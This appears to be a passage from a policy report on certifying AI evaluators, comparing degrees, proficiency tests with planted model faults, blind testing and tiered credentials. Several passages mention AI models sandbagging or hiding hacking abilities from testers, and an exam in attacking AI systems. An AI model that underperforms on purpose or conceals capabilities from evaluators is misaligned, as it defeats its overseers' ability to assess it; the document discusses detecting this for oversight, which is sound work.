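Law is the best model for certifying evaluators and auditors by their training and qualifications, because one American state still admits lawyers based on their degrees. Under Wisconsin's "diploma privilege", graduates of the state's two law schools, at the University of Wisconsin and Marquette University, can practise there without taking a bar exam. According to the Wisconsin Court System's *Admission to the practice of law in Wisconsin*, the law school vouches for each graduate's legal competence, while the Board of Bar Examiners decides whether the graduate has the character and fitness to practise.

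The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *SCR Chapter 40* sets the requirements. The school must certify that the graduate earned at least 84 credits. At least 60 must come from a list of legal subjects, and 30 of those from compulsory subjects, which include evidence, contracts, criminal law and professional ethics. If the court asks, the dean must file a statement showing which courses meet the requirements and how much of each course covers each area of law. The University of Wisconsin Law School's *Wisconsin Diploma Privilege Requirements* (2025) also requires at least a C average in the courses that count.

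Wisconsin's diploma privilege moves the quality check from the graduate to the school. The state relies on the American Bar Association (ABA) to approve the school, on a state list of subjects to control what the school teaches, and on the dean to report accurately who has completed them, rather than testing graduates' legal knowledge. Graduates of a law school with only provisional ABA approval may take Wisconsin's bar exam, but diploma privilege requires full approval, presumably because no later exam would catch the school's mistakes.

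When it works, the arrangement collects far more evidence about each person than an exam could. Professors grade students in many subjects over several years, and the dean has a continuing duty to report anything that reflects badly on an applicant's character. The disadvantage is that errors are no longer independent. When a school lowers its standards, it admits a whole class of weak lawyers rather than the single one a bar examiner admits by marking a paper too generously. The school also has an interest in its students' success, so it needs outside oversight.

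Wisconsin can offer this diploma privilege partly because it has only two law schools. In 2009, Steven Levine and 71 other members of the state bar asked the Wisconsin Supreme Court to extend the privilege to graduates of every ABA-approved school or abolish it (*In the matter of the petition to amend or repeal Supreme Court*, 2010). The court refused. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley said the privilege worked well and cited the unique relationship between the two schools and the state's courts (*Diploma privilege challenge defeated*, The Daily Cardinal, 2010). A certifier of AI evaluators would have no such relationship with dozens of universities in different countries.

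The state still needs an exam for everyone else. In July 2026 it held its first Uniform Bar Examination, a two-day test whose scores other states also accept, and 122 people registered. Chief Justice Jill Karofsky presented the change as a way to ease the state's shortage of lawyers, according to the Wisconsin Court System's *First Uniform Bar Examination expands pathway to practice in Wisconsin*. This somewhat weakens the claim that courses enlarge the pool, because a credential tied to a few approved schools does little for competent people who trained elsewhere. However, the court still uses a course to teach some of what it wants these lawyers to know, since those who pass the exam must also complete 21 hours of instruction in Wisconsin law and practice, including two on ethics and professional responsibility.

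### What AI evaluation would need

To copy Wisconsin, AI evaluators would first have to agree on a curriculum. They would need to decide which subjects are their equivalents of contracts and evidence, and what to teach in each. Plausible candidates are experimental design, statistics, elicitation, safeguard testing, report writing and ethics.

Universities would then have to offer the courses, and an accreditor would have to approve them. ABET, an American non-profit, accredits degree programmes in engineering, computing and science. Kalkar and colleagues cite it as a precedent for overseeing IVOs, but its work is closer to approving these courses. ABET publishes its criteria, sends experts in the field to review programmes, reassesses them periodically and has a formal appeals procedure.

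The accreditor may struggle most to find inspectors. They have to judge whether a course teaches students to detect sandbagging or only to define it, and most people who can do that are working evaluators. The accreditor would therefore draw on the same small pool that the courses are meant to enlarge, and some of its inspectors would have taught the courses or hired their graduates. Inspectors would also find it difficult to compare courses without a common test of the students, so a profession that intended to do without a final exam might still need one to check its schools.

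All of this could be done, but it would probably take years. Sharma accepts that her own proposal would be slow, but replies that every other form of regulation is slow too. In the meantime, a certifier could count general degrees and supervised work, as ISO/IEC 42006 does.

### Does a curriculum fix a method too early?

The main objection to certifying training and qualifications is that a curriculum commits to a method before anyone knows whether it works. Certification then spreads the method even if it is bad, because students learn it, accreditors inspect for it, and evaluators who do something better have to justify departing from what everyone else learned.

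A serious worry is that a committee writing a syllabus from the existing research would be choosing largely among proposals. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits of how AI systems work together with other components and their surroundings. It found more than 28 distinct approaches, and 65.5% of the documents conceptualised or proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. The review covers only one kind of audit, and its searches ended in November 2024.

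Sharma answers a similar complaint about AI engineering by noting that other professions started with crude minimum standards that ruled out the worst practices, then developed more refined guidelines. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work. She also observes that people now build models without a rudimentary grasp of the statistics involved. Teaching them statistics would not commit anyone to a disputed method. As an example of a more mature standard, she cites the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, for which thousands of experts spent six years reviewing the literature, drafting standards, testing them in the field and opening them to public criticism. Six years would be too slow for AI, but a smaller version could at least show which methods had failed a trial.

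Defenders of training can add that tests are open to the same objection. Kalkar and colleagues point out that showing an evaluator applies a method properly doesn't establish that the method supports the conclusions drawn from it. An examiner who marks candidates on whether they followed an approved procedure ties them to that procedure as firmly as a teacher does.

That reply works against tests that grade procedure, but not against an auditing game, where candidates may look for the hidden flaw however they like. Someone with an unfashionable method can still pass, whereas an accredited course has to teach particular methods. The case for certifying training is therefore most convincing when the required curriculum is small: statistics, experimental design, record-keeping, confidentiality, and practice in recognising when the evidence is too weak for a conclusion. These should stay useful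 whichever evaluation methods become standard. But with a small curriculum, a client would have less evidence about whether Keller can find a hidden fault in a new model.

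## The case for certifying demonstrated performance

The most direct way to learn whether Ruth Keller, the hypothetical candidate, can find a hidden fault in an AI model is to give her a model that has one. Supporters of this approach accept that her degree and two years at the testing firm may help her prepare, but they would certify her based on whether she finds the fault.

### Testing the work itself

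If Keller reports that a model will not help an amateur carry out a cyberattack, the people relying on her finding need to know how often she is right about such things. Her degree is only indirect evidence of that, while a test with known answers gives a direct estimate. The test can also show how often she misses real faults and how often she reports faults that aren't there. A training record cannot distinguish these two kinds of mistake, and a developer deciding whether to release a model would want to know which one its evaluator tends to make.

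A test also admits people who have skill but no formal training. Someone who taught herself to get past AI safeguards would have little to list on an application that asks for degrees and supervised hours, yet she may be better at the work than Keller. This matters more in a field that draws most of its evaluators from a few overlapping social circles. Tests cost money too, but a capable outsider can more easily spare a fortnight for a test than several years for training.

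A common test would also help courses. AI evaluation has no agreed curriculum, and a committee writing one now would have to guess which topics matter most. If graduates had to take a common test, teachers could design their courses around it and drop whatever did not help. The results would also expose weak courses. Under Wisconsin's diploma privilege, a law school that lowers its standards can send a whole class of weak lawyers into practice before anyone notices. With a common test, a course whose graduates kept missing sandbagging would probably stand out within a year or two. Comparing courses would need some care, because a selective university's students might do well whatever it taught them.

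### The proposal for proficiency tests

Kalkar and colleagues propose proficiency tests for AI evaluators, modelled on those used in forensic laboratories. Evaluators would show that they can design an evaluation, apply methods, interpret results and recognise when the evidence is too weak for a conclusion. An outside provider would run the tests, because an IVO cannot credibly certify its own staff. The provider would follow ISO/IEC 17043, the international standard for the competence, impartiality and consistent operation of proficiency-testing providers.

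Where feasible, the provider would then hide some test cases in evaluators' routine work to check whether the skill they showed in the exam carries over. Evaluators would have to recertify periodically, and an IVO's designation would depend on its staff holding current certification, so a firm that employed weak evaluators could lose its designation.

ISO/IEC 17043 would help ensure that a provider treats candidates fairly and consistently. But it applies to proficiency tests in every field, so it cannot specify what makes a good test case for sandbagging. Someone has to build those cases, and that will be expensive. Kalkar and colleagues propose paying for part of this work through open grants from a pooled fund, to which AI companies would be legally required to contribute.

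The proposal's suggested model for a credential, IAPP's AI governance certification, fits badly with the rest of the proposal because it has a multiple-choice exam. The paper may be referring to IAPP's administration rather than its exam. If a certifier copied the exam too, Keller could earn the credential without evaluating anything.

### A 24-hour exam in attacking AI systems

Penetration testers break into computer systems with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. A certifier can examine this kind of work directly, as OffSec does in OSAI, its exam in attacking AI systems. Each candidate gets 24 hours in a simulated company network that uses AI, then another 24 hours to submit a written report. A supervisor monitors the candidate remotely.

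The network has ten machines, eight of which carry points. A machine with an AI weakness is worth 15 points and one with a conventional weakness is worth 10. The exception is the central server that both routes lead to, which is worth 5. The total is 100 and the pass mark is 75. Six machines form two separate chains of three. A candidate who completed only one chain, the central server and the one standalone target would score at most 65, so a candidate has to make progress on both chains to pass.

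To earn points for breaking into a target, candidates must submit a report that documents every step, with screenshots, so that a technically competent reader could repeat the attack. Poor documentation can reduce the score for a target to zero, and candidates cannot add anything after submitting. The exam is open-book and allows any tool, including AI tools, which OffSec expects candidates to use heavily.

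Candidates book the exam through a course. OffSec's *AI-300* describes 50 to 100 hours of material for experienced security professionals, with prices starting at $1,749. The scoring does not depend on a degree or years of experience. According to OffSec, the earliest exam date was July 15, 2026, so it is too early to know how well OSAI holders do in their jobs.

OSAI leaves out much of an AI safety evaluator's work. The candidate does not decide what to test, estimate whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or work out whether it is sandbagging. Nor does the candidate compare a developer's claims with its records, as an AI auditor would. The exam also does little to test whether a candidate can recognise a sound system. Two of the ten machines are deliberately not vulnerable, but they are included for realism and carry no points, so a candidate who wrongly suspects them loses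 only time. This omission matters because an evaluator's main conclusion is often that no fault was found, and clients most need to be able to trust that conclusion.

The exam is also easier to mark than most AI evaluations would be, because reaching the protected machine proves that the candidate broke in. A report that a model lacks some dangerous ability has no such proof, so an examiner needs to know in advance whether the model has that ability.

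### Declared and blind tests in forensic science

Forensic laboratories have long taken tests with known answers because accreditation requires them. Most are declared tests, in which a vendor supplies samples and the analysts know they are being tested. In a blind test, the laboratory receives a mock case that looks like ordinary police evidence. When Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) announced an expansion of its blind testing, it said analysts in every crime laboratory in the country knew when they were taking a proficiency test.

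Laboratories may perform worse when they don't know they are being tested. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, cite a 1977 study in which laboratories received both blind samples and samples they knew were tests. The laboratories missed more and raised more false alarms on the blind samples.

Houston's mock cases take some effort to make. Staff from a separate quality division invent a suspect, obtain a real police case number, prepare the evidence and take it to the police property room. For a drunk-driving case, they buy blood with a known alcohol concentration and remove the vendor's label. Some police officers let the staff submit requests in the officers' names. By 2018 the laboratory aimed for blind cases to equal 5% of each section's monthly casework.

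Between September 2015 and December 2018, the quality division submitted 973 blind cases. Analysts completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51, or just under 6%, as tests. The clues included handwriting too neat for a police officer and a gun that one examiner thought "smelled familiar". The laboratory rewards a correct guess with a coffee-shop gift card and charges a dollar for a wrong one. Staff have learned from the guesses and now write more messily or with the other hand.

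A perfect record on 901 cases is less impressive than it sounds, because a case can be "satisfactory" even when the analyst did not find the right answer. For example, a case still counts as satisfactory if a fingerprint search fails to list the right person among the candidates. *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) covers 376 fingerprints from 144 of Houston's blind cases. When the true source was in the database, the search listed it only 41.7% of the time.

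The firearms results raise a similar problem. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 blind cases completed by June 2021. Examiners never matched items from different guns and never ruled out a true match, but they called 40.3% of all comparisons inconclusive, including 74% of those between items from different guns. The laboratory had deliberately included damaged and difficult samples, so many of these answers may have been appropriate. However, an examiner who called every comparison inconclusive would also have made no false matches or false exclusions. Two examiners agreed on each conclusion, so the results are better evidence about the laboratory than about any individual examiner.

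Blind cases can reveal faults that an exam would not. In one, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box for a fingerprint check, and the laboratory added a third person to look for the tick. Supplies cost little for most disciplines, but toxicology supplies cost about $29,000 in 2018. Hundl and colleagues think a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time staff.

Declared tests are often too easy. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) reports that error rates on one major provider's firearms tests are generally 1% or less, and that the provider's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier. In 2023, though, the provider sent out a test in which none of the four questioned bullets came from the gun being checked, and about 22% of examiners wrongly matched at least one. On the three harder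 bullets, about 19% of answers were false matches. Some participants had assumed that at least one bullet must match.

The 2023 test was declared, yet it exposed more outright errors than Houston's blind firearms cases did. The two are not directly comparable, because the samples and examiners differed and Houston reported agreed conclusions. Still, the difference suggests that hiding a test is not enough to make it informative. The cases also have to be hard, and the right answer has to be "no" often enough that candidates cannot assume a match. A few examiners failed to rule out the fourth bullet, which came from a different type of gun. Scurich and Albright attribute this to gaps in basic training. A common test should reveal such weaknesses in a course.

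### Grading real work in Oregon

A certifier could also grade work that candidates have already done for clients. Oregon has offered lawyers a version of this as an alternative to the bar exam since 2024. Oregon State Bar's *Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination (SPPE) Handbook for Provisional Licensees* (2026) requires 675 hours of work under a supervising lawyer, eight pieces of legal writing, and records of two client meetings and two negotiations. Candidates still need a law degree and passes in eight named subjects, so the portfolio replaces only the exam. Examiners grade each piece of work for minimum competence, so completing the hours is not enough to qualify.

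The Oregon State Bar's *Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination (SPPE) Regulations for Portfolio Submission and Grading* (2025) tells examiners to calibrate their marking on sample work during each grading session and to use published criteria. At least two examiners mark each piece of writing if reasonably possible. Candidates remove identifying details, and supervisors sign with a confidential number, so that examiners do not know whose work they are reading. Examiners see only the documentation of client meetings and negotiations, and rely on the supervisor, rather than their own observation, for the rest.

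Pampena (2026), in *New Pathways to Practice*, describes Bayley Rea, who studied for the bar exam in intensive-care rooms during her father's last illness and did not pass. She qualified through the portfolio in about seven months, compared with an average of 11 months for candidates in the programme's first year, and the firm that supervised her then hired her. Her supervisor, Molly Tucker Hasenbank, thought the route was probably harder than the exam in some respects, because examiners were grading Rea's ability to be a lawyer instead of her memory. She also estimated that supervising amounted to one and a half times her normal caseload. She is hardly neutral, since her firm had trouble attracting lawyers to a small town, but the case shows how an exam can exclude someone an employer wants to hire.

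Keller could assemble a similar portfolio from her evaluation reports, with the clients' secrets removed. Examiners could check whether her conclusions followed from her evidence and whether she was honest about what she did not test, but not whether she missed a fault, since nobody knows every fault in a real model. Oregon's candidates also choose which work to submit and can replace a piece that fails with a new one. Under those rules, Keller's portfolio would show that she can write eight competent reports, but not how many poor ones she wrote as well. A certifier could reduce this problem by picking her reports at random, as Kalkar and colleagues suggest for some checks on IVOs.

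### A test for Ruth Keller

Suppose an independent provider gives Keller nine models and ten working days. Each model comes with a broad worry, such as whether it hides its hacking ability from testers, and she has to decide how to investigate. Three have a planted fault, and five are sound, as far as the provider can tell. The provider gives her so little access to the ninth that nobody could settle the question.

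Keller does not know these numbers. Scurich and Albright warn that people judge a case differently when they know how often to expect a certain answer, as seems to have happened in 2023. They also want tests to vary in difficulty, because a test that nearly everyone passes cannot separate the best candidates from the worst.

For each model, Keller reports that she found a fault, found none, or cannot tell. She states the probability that the model has a fault, lists what she did and did not test, and gives her evidence. Two examiners who do not know her name mark the reports, much as in Oregon. The provider then calculates three figures from the eight models whose answers it knows:

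- The detection rate is the share of faulty models that she flagged.
- The false alarm rate is the share of sound models that she flagged.
- The Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting, marks her stated confidence. For each model, the provider takes the probability she gave, subtracts 1 if the model was faulty or 0 if it was sound, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

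Say Keller flags two of the faulty models, at 90% and 80%, and misses the third, giving it 30%. She wrongly flags one sound model at 70%, and gives the other four 10%, 10%, 10% and 20%. The table compares her with three candidates who did no work.

| Candidate | Faulty models flagged | Sound models flagged | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keller | 2 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 0.14 |
| Flags every model, at 100% | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 0.63 |
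| Clears every model, at 0% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 0.38 |
| Answers "cannot tell" every time, at 50% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 0.25 |

The candidate who flags everything would beat Keller if the provider counted only detections, and the two who never flag anything would beat her if it counted only false alarms. Houston's inconclusive results present the second problem. The provider therefore needs all three figures, although eight models are too few to separate Keller from someone slightly better or worse. The ninth model tests whether she admits that the evidence is too thin. The candidate who always answers "cannot tell" gets that model right by default, so the result is useful only alongside those from the other eight.

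The provider may find it hardest to guarantee that the models with no planted faults are actually sound. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports that 89 of 317 blind cases in Houston were negative samples. A laboratory can be fairly sure when blood contains no alcohol, but the provider of an AI test knows only which faults it planted, not whether the model has others. Even in Houston the expected answer was sometimes wrong. An analyst once reported methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine, because the quality division had contaminated it. If Keller reports a fault that nobody planted, the provider should try to reproduce it before counting it as a false alarm.

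Hiding a later test in Keller's ordinary work would be harder still. If she does a dozen evaluations a year, Houston's 5% rate would give her one blind case every 20 months. Houston relied on the police to make its cases believable. Here, an AI developer would have to pose as a client and keep the secret, which may not work for long in a field where evaluators and developers' staff often know one another. It might be easier to plant one false result in the data from a real evaluation, see whether she notices, and correct it before the report goes out.

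### Do people just learn to pass the test?

The usual objection to performance tests is that candidates and courses will prepare for the test, and the score will then mean less. Planted faults seem especially open to this because, if a provider always plants them in the same way, candidates may learn to spot traces of the planting without getting better at finding natural faults. Keller may also work more carefully during a ten-day exam than on a Friday with a client waiting. In *Latent Print Proficiency Testing*, Gardner, Kelley and Pan (2019) surveyed 198 fingerprint examiners who had just taken a declared test, and their results suggest that examiners may behave differently in such tests than in casework.

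Supporters can reply that preparing for a test does harm only to the extent that the test differs from the job. If Keller spends three months looking for hidden faults in unfamiliar models and writing up what she finds, she gets much of the training a good course would give her. Someone who spends three months memorising multiple-choice answers learns much less, so the objection counts more against knowledge exams.

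The provider can also make cramming less useful. It could retire each model after one use, ask several teams to plant faults by different methods, and include some faults that arose by accident. Hidden tests would deal with the problem of effort, since candidates can't make a special effort on a test they don't recognise. To limit commercial pressure, the certifier should choose the provider, because candidates or their employers may choose an easy one.

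All of this would make the test expensive, and small evaluation firms might struggle to pay for it without a subsidy. Even with one, a provider could use only the kinds of fault that somebody has already thought of or come across, so a perfect score would still be weak evidence that Keller would notice a new kind.

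## The case for requiring both

The ten-day test for Ruth Keller, the hypothetical candidate, could include only faults that someone had already found or thought to plant. Her course could cover many more, but its certificate would not show how well she finds any of them. Supporters of requiring both training and a test hope that each will stop some unfit candidates whom the other lets through. Their proposals mostly leave open how a certifier should combine the two kinds of evidence, although who passes depends on it.

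### Tiers, tracks and layers

Brundage and colleagues propose a credential for people who audit the developers of the most advanced models. Candidates would start with a foundational tier in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. They could then add endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended). People without the credential could still work on audits in limited roles, such as technical analysis.

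The proposal does not specify what evidence each tier would require. A course and a knowledge exam would suit the foundational tier, because every auditor needs the same basic material. A practical test would suit many of the endorsements, since an examiner can ask a cybersecurity specialist to break into a system. This arrangement would also give academic researchers a fairly quick route into auditing, which Brundage and colleagues particularly want. A graduate student in microbiology may already have the technical skill for a biosecurity endorsement and lack only the training in how to audit.

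Groves and colleagues recommend dividing certification into tracks, and one interviewee suggested tracks for technical testing, risk management and legal evaluation. The idea of separate layers for newcomers and experienced practitioners also came from a single interviewee. A certifier could assess newcomers on their training, since they have no work to review, and experienced practitioners on reviews of their evaluations. That would let Keller join the first layer now and submit her reports for the second in a few years.

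A credential can have several parts and still not test performance. The privacy association IAPP runs four certification programmes, and every question in its exams is multiple choice, according to its *Certification FAQs*. A specialist could therefore earn certifications from all four without an examiner ever watching her work.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest a "Certified Evaluation Professional" credential modeled on IAPP's AI governance certification. It would have the same weakness if it copied IAPP's exam. If it also copied IAPP's study requirements, it would not guarantee training, because IAPP advises at least 30 hours of study but does not require a course.

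The new credential and the paper's proficiency tests could still be combined. A computer can mark a multiple-choice exam, so a certifier could use one to screen candidates before examiners spend time on a ten-day test. But Kalkar and colleagues do not require people to pass the proficiency test to be certified. They would make an IVO's designation depend on its staff being certified. If certification required only the exam, Keller's firm could keep its designation even after she had missed every fault in a proficiency test. The simplest fix would be for her certificate to lapse unless she had recently passed a proficiency test.

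Britain has not settled how to combine the evidence either. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes certification as a chance to develop knowledge, and registration as an assessment of someone's existing skills, knowledge and experience. In June 2026, a minister announced the consortium promised in the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the consortium and says the consortium's members still have to consider whether to certify people or register them.

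### Four ways to combine the evidence

Joan Pike, another invented candidate, taught herself to get past AI safeguards. She has no degree and has never worked for a testing firm. A third candidate is an IT auditor with 20 years' experience and several audit qualifications who has rarely tested an AI model. Suppose a certifier gives each candidate two scores out of 100, one for training and experience and one for performance on a test.

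| Rule | Keller (training 70, test 65) | Pike (training 10, test 95) | IT auditor (training 95, test 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores must reach 60 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The average must reach 60 | Passes with 67.5 | Fails with 52.5 | Passes with 67.5 |
| Either score must reach 60 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A training score of 30 admits a person to the test, where the pass mark is 60 | Passes | Cannot take the test | Fails |

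Keller passes under every rule, so the choice of rule matters mainly for people with uneven records. Requiring 60 on both scores excludes the auditor, who did badly on the test, but also Pike, who did best on it.

Averaging lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, and the result depends on the weights. If the test counted double, Keller and Pike would tie on 67 and the auditor would fail with 58. With equal weights, a client could hire the auditor because of his certificate and get someone who misses many of the faults. IAPP similarly marks its exams on the total number of correct answers, with no minimum for any section, so a candidate can make up for a weak subject with a strong one.

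Letting candidates qualify by either route works best when the routes are about equally demanding. Oregon aims for this by grading lawyers' portfolios for the same minimum competence that its bar exam is meant to establish. If one route is easier, weak candidates will choose it, and a client who sees only the certificate cannot tell which route the holder took. The auditor here would qualify on his record without having to pass the test.

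Using training as an entry requirement can have the same result as requiring both. If the entry score were 60, exactly the same people would pass. The certifier would save money by testing fewer candidates, but it would never discover that Pike could score 95. If the entry score were 30, Pike could qualify for the test by taking a short course in confidentiality, experimental design and report writing, which she probably needs anyway. A low entry score looks like the most promising of the four rules for AI evaluators, because the training most likely to stay useful is also fairly brief.

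### What a second requirement adds

Suppose 200 people apply for a credential, and half of them are fit for the work. A training requirement lets through 80 of the 100 fit people and 40 of the unfit. A test lets through 80 of the fit and 20 of the unfit. If, within each group, meeting one requirement does not change a person's chance of meeting the other, requiring both would certify 64 fit people (80% of 80) and 8 unfit people (20% of 40).

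| Requirement | Fit people certified | Fit people shut out | Unfit people certified | Unfit share of those certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 80 | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Test only | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| Both | 64 | 36 | 8 | 11% |
| Either | 96 | 4 | 52 | 35% |

Adding a training requirement to the test excludes 12 unfit evaluators and 16 fit ones. This may be worthwhile if one unfit evaluator could miss a catastrophic danger. It is less worthwhile if there are too few evaluators, because some models would then go without an outside evaluation.

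The benefit also depends on the two requirements letting through different unfit people. If the 20 unfit people who pass the test do so because they were coached for it on their training course, all 20 will also meet the training requirement, so adding that requirement will exclude none of them.

A second test might do better than a training requirement. With the same figures, 64 fit people and only 4 unfit ones would pass two tests whose errors were unrelated. Supporters of requiring both therefore need to explain what training adds that another test would not. Their case is good for confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which a practical test barely measures, and fair for faults too rare to appear in any feasible number of tests. It is weaker for years of experience, if the years serve mainly as a rough guide to skill that a test could measure directly.

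Retakes somewhat strengthen the case for requiring both. An unfit candidate with a 20% chance of passing the test has about a 49% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts. Reapplying does not improve a candidate's chance of meeting a training requirement, so the requirement would still stop 60 of the 100 unfit people. A certifier could get part of this benefit more easily by limiting retakes.

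### How American doctors qualify

American medicine requires several kinds of evidence, mostly in sequence. A future doctor earns a degree from an accredited medical school, passes a series of national exams and works under supervision in a hospital as a resident. State boards usually grant a licence after one to three years of residency, though most residents stay for three to seven years to complete a specialty. They can then take a specialty board's exam, such as the one for surgery. Someone like Pike could not sit the licensing exams, however good she was at diagnosis, because she would have no medical degree.

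The licensing exams mainly test knowledge and reasoning, especially since the main one dropped its clinical skills test in 2021. Most of the evidence about a doctor's performance therefore comes from the residency, which is hard to classify as either training or a test. Residents must complete a set period, as on a course, but senior doctors also watch them treat real patients, and the programme director must confirm at the end that they can practise without supervision.

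A medical licence is general, and specialty certification is legally voluntary, although many hospitals and insurers expect it. This structure resembles the foundational tier and endorsements that Brundage and colleagues propose. AI evaluation has no equivalent of the residency, which may be the hardest part to copy. An evaluation firm could employ trainees on paid work, as hospitals do. But a resident's mistake can come to light within days if the patient gets worse, whereas an evaluator's supervisor may never learn of a fault they both missed.

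### The 1,500-hour rule for airline pilots

American airline pilots must have a set amount of flying experience and pass tests. According to *Aviation Workforce* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, a captain or first officer (the co-pilot) at a network or regional airline needs an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally requires 1,500 hours of flying. Before they get the job, pilots also take knowledge tests, oral evaluations and practical exams. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) designates experienced pilots from outside the agency to conduct practical flight tests.

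The hours must include particular kinds of flying, so a pilot cannot reach the total only by making short local flights on clear days. *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety* (Perkinson, 2026) lists minimums of 500 hours of cross-country flying, 250 in command, 100 at night and 75 on instruments.

Some pilots can start with fewer hours under a restricted certificate. Military pilots need 750 hours, graduates of approved bachelor's degrees in aviation 1,000, and graduates of approved associate degrees 1,250. Training can therefore replace up to half of the required hours, but an outstanding result in the practical test does not reduce them.

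Congress ordered the change in 2010, after a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in February 2009 and killed 50 people. Until then, many regional airlines had hired first officers with as few as 250 hours. Perkinson, who writes for the pilots' union ALPA, says the rule has saved lives. He points to nearly 1,100 deaths in US airline accidents during the 20 years before the change, and a 99.8% fall in the fatality rate between 2010 and 2024.

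These figures are weak evidence for the hours requirement itself. The same law also brought better pilot records, stricter limits on flight and duty time, and training in how to recover from a loss of control. The safer period also began years before the regulation that put the hours requirement into effect, the FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013).

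The case against the rule is not conclusive either. According to Aviation Week's *ALPA Misleads On Safety, And It’s Hurting US Small Community Service*, the first officer on the Colgan flight had 2,244 hours, well above the new minimum, and almost all other countries require only about 250. The first officer's hours make the rule an odd response to that crash, but one crash cannot show how experience affects safety on average. The comparison with other countries would be more useful with their accident rates, though differences in pilot training may also affect those rates.

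An FAA advisory committee would have let coursework replace much more of the flying. AVweb's *Committee Challenges New 1500 Hr Requirement For FO's* reports that the committee recommended 500 actual hours, with credit for academic training making up the rest. Perkinson says that a committee co-chaired by ALPA, apparently the same one, affirmed the merit of a minimum number of hours. Both accounts may be right, since 500 hours is also a minimum.

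In 2022 Republic Airways asked the FAA to let it hire graduates of its own academy with 750 flight hours, the minimum for military pilots. *Bending the 1,500-Hour Rule?* (Werfelman, 2022) reported that regional airlines supported the request and pilot groups opposed it. The FAA refused on the grounds that it would reduce safety (Koenig, 2022). AVweb's *FAA Denies Republic Airways 1,500-Hour Exemption Petition* quotes the agency's finding that the academy's past results did not show that its programme was comparable enough to military training. The FAA expected strong evidence from an airline that wanted to replace hours with training, although the evidence for the hours requirement is itself thin.

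Both sides also have money at stake, since airlines can hire more cheaply when more people qualify and pilots gain when fewer do. Regional airlines raised average starting pay for first officers from about $52 an hour in 2021 to about $93 in 2024 to attract and keep pilots, according to GAO. Established AI evaluators would have a similar reason to favour high entry requirements. A certifier could make such disputes easier to settle by testing some applicants who lack the required experience and comparing their results with those of applicants who have it.

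### Cost and a small workforce

Requiring both is the most expensive option for candidates and certifiers. In 2021, an American degree with flight training cost an average of $85,745 for in-state students and $138,511 for others, according to GAO. AI evaluators would not need aircraft, but they would have to pay for a course and take time off work for the test. The certifier would have to build the tests. Brundage and colleagues list six possible specialties, and if each needed nine models like the ones in Keller's test, the certifier would need 54, plus replacements for any it retired.

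The workforce is also small. The UK government estimates that about 12,500 people work in AI assurance in Britain, and providers report difficulty finding employees with the full range of skills. The government thinks it may be premature to set up a regulated industry body and professional standard immediately.

Aviation shows what can happen when demand suddenly rises for workers who take a long time to train. During the pilot shortage of 2022, one large airline ended regional service at 29 airports. Airlines and other groups that GAO interviewed traced the shortage to early retirements during the pandemic, so the hours rule was not the main cause. But new pilots need years to qualify. Demand for AI evaluators could rise as quickly if more states require audits.

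Supporters of tiers reply that only some members of a team need the full credential. Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to coordinate any specialist subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit. If only the lead had to meet both requirements, a team of five would need just one person who did. Keller could work under the lead while she gained experience, and Pike could test safeguards without a degree. The 36 fit people the double requirement excluded in the earlier example could still do useful work.

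A certifier could also spread the requirements over time. Sensiba, an audit firm, has provisional accreditation to audit AI agents against a standard called AIUC-1, and will receive full accreditation after completing an audit under observation. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* describes Singapore's scheme for firms that test AI, which checks both technical competence and track record. Both schemes cover firms, but a certifier could give Keller a provisional certificate for her training and a full one once she passed the test. Pilots with a restricted certificate do this in the opposite order, passing the tests first and completing their 1,500 hours while working as first officers.

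Alternative routes help only if someone finishes setting them up. In 2024 Congress gave the FAA until November of that year to establish requirements for an enhanced training programme for restricted certificates. In February 2026 the FAA told GAO that it had settled the requirements internally but had no date for issuing them.

Tiers also depend heavily on the lead auditor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead could act as a front for a subcontractor who does all the work. They think requiring leads to sign their findings may help, since this has improved results in financial auditing. A signature would give the lead a reason to check Pike's work, but not the skill. If the lead cannot tell whether Pike tried hard enough to get past a safeguard, the client is in practice relying on Pike, whom nobody has certified.

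## The case for checking audits and firms instead of individuals

A client who unknowingly relies on Joan Pike, the hypothetical self-taught tester, wants a sound audit and has little reason to care how she qualified. Sceptics of personal credentials would therefore check the finished audit and the firm that sold it. They doubt that certifying Pike or Ruth Keller would protect clients much, whether the certificate was based on training or on a test.

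### Why a personal credential may tell clients little

Shea Brown, who runs BABL AI, a company that certifies AI auditors, says that evaluators' LinkedIn profiles "sound amazing" but leave clients wondering whether these people have ever done the work. He makes the point in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, published by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs. Fathom adds that existing credentials often prove very little, and it calls for better accreditation for both organisations and individuals. A sceptic would reply that a client who cannot judge an evaluator probably cannot judge the evaluator's certifier either.

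Experienced people may also skip the credential, so that mostly beginners hold it. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues that many people "in the trenches" already have the expertise and don't need another certification. A law or a few large clients could prevent this by requiring the credential, though some experts might then leave the field.

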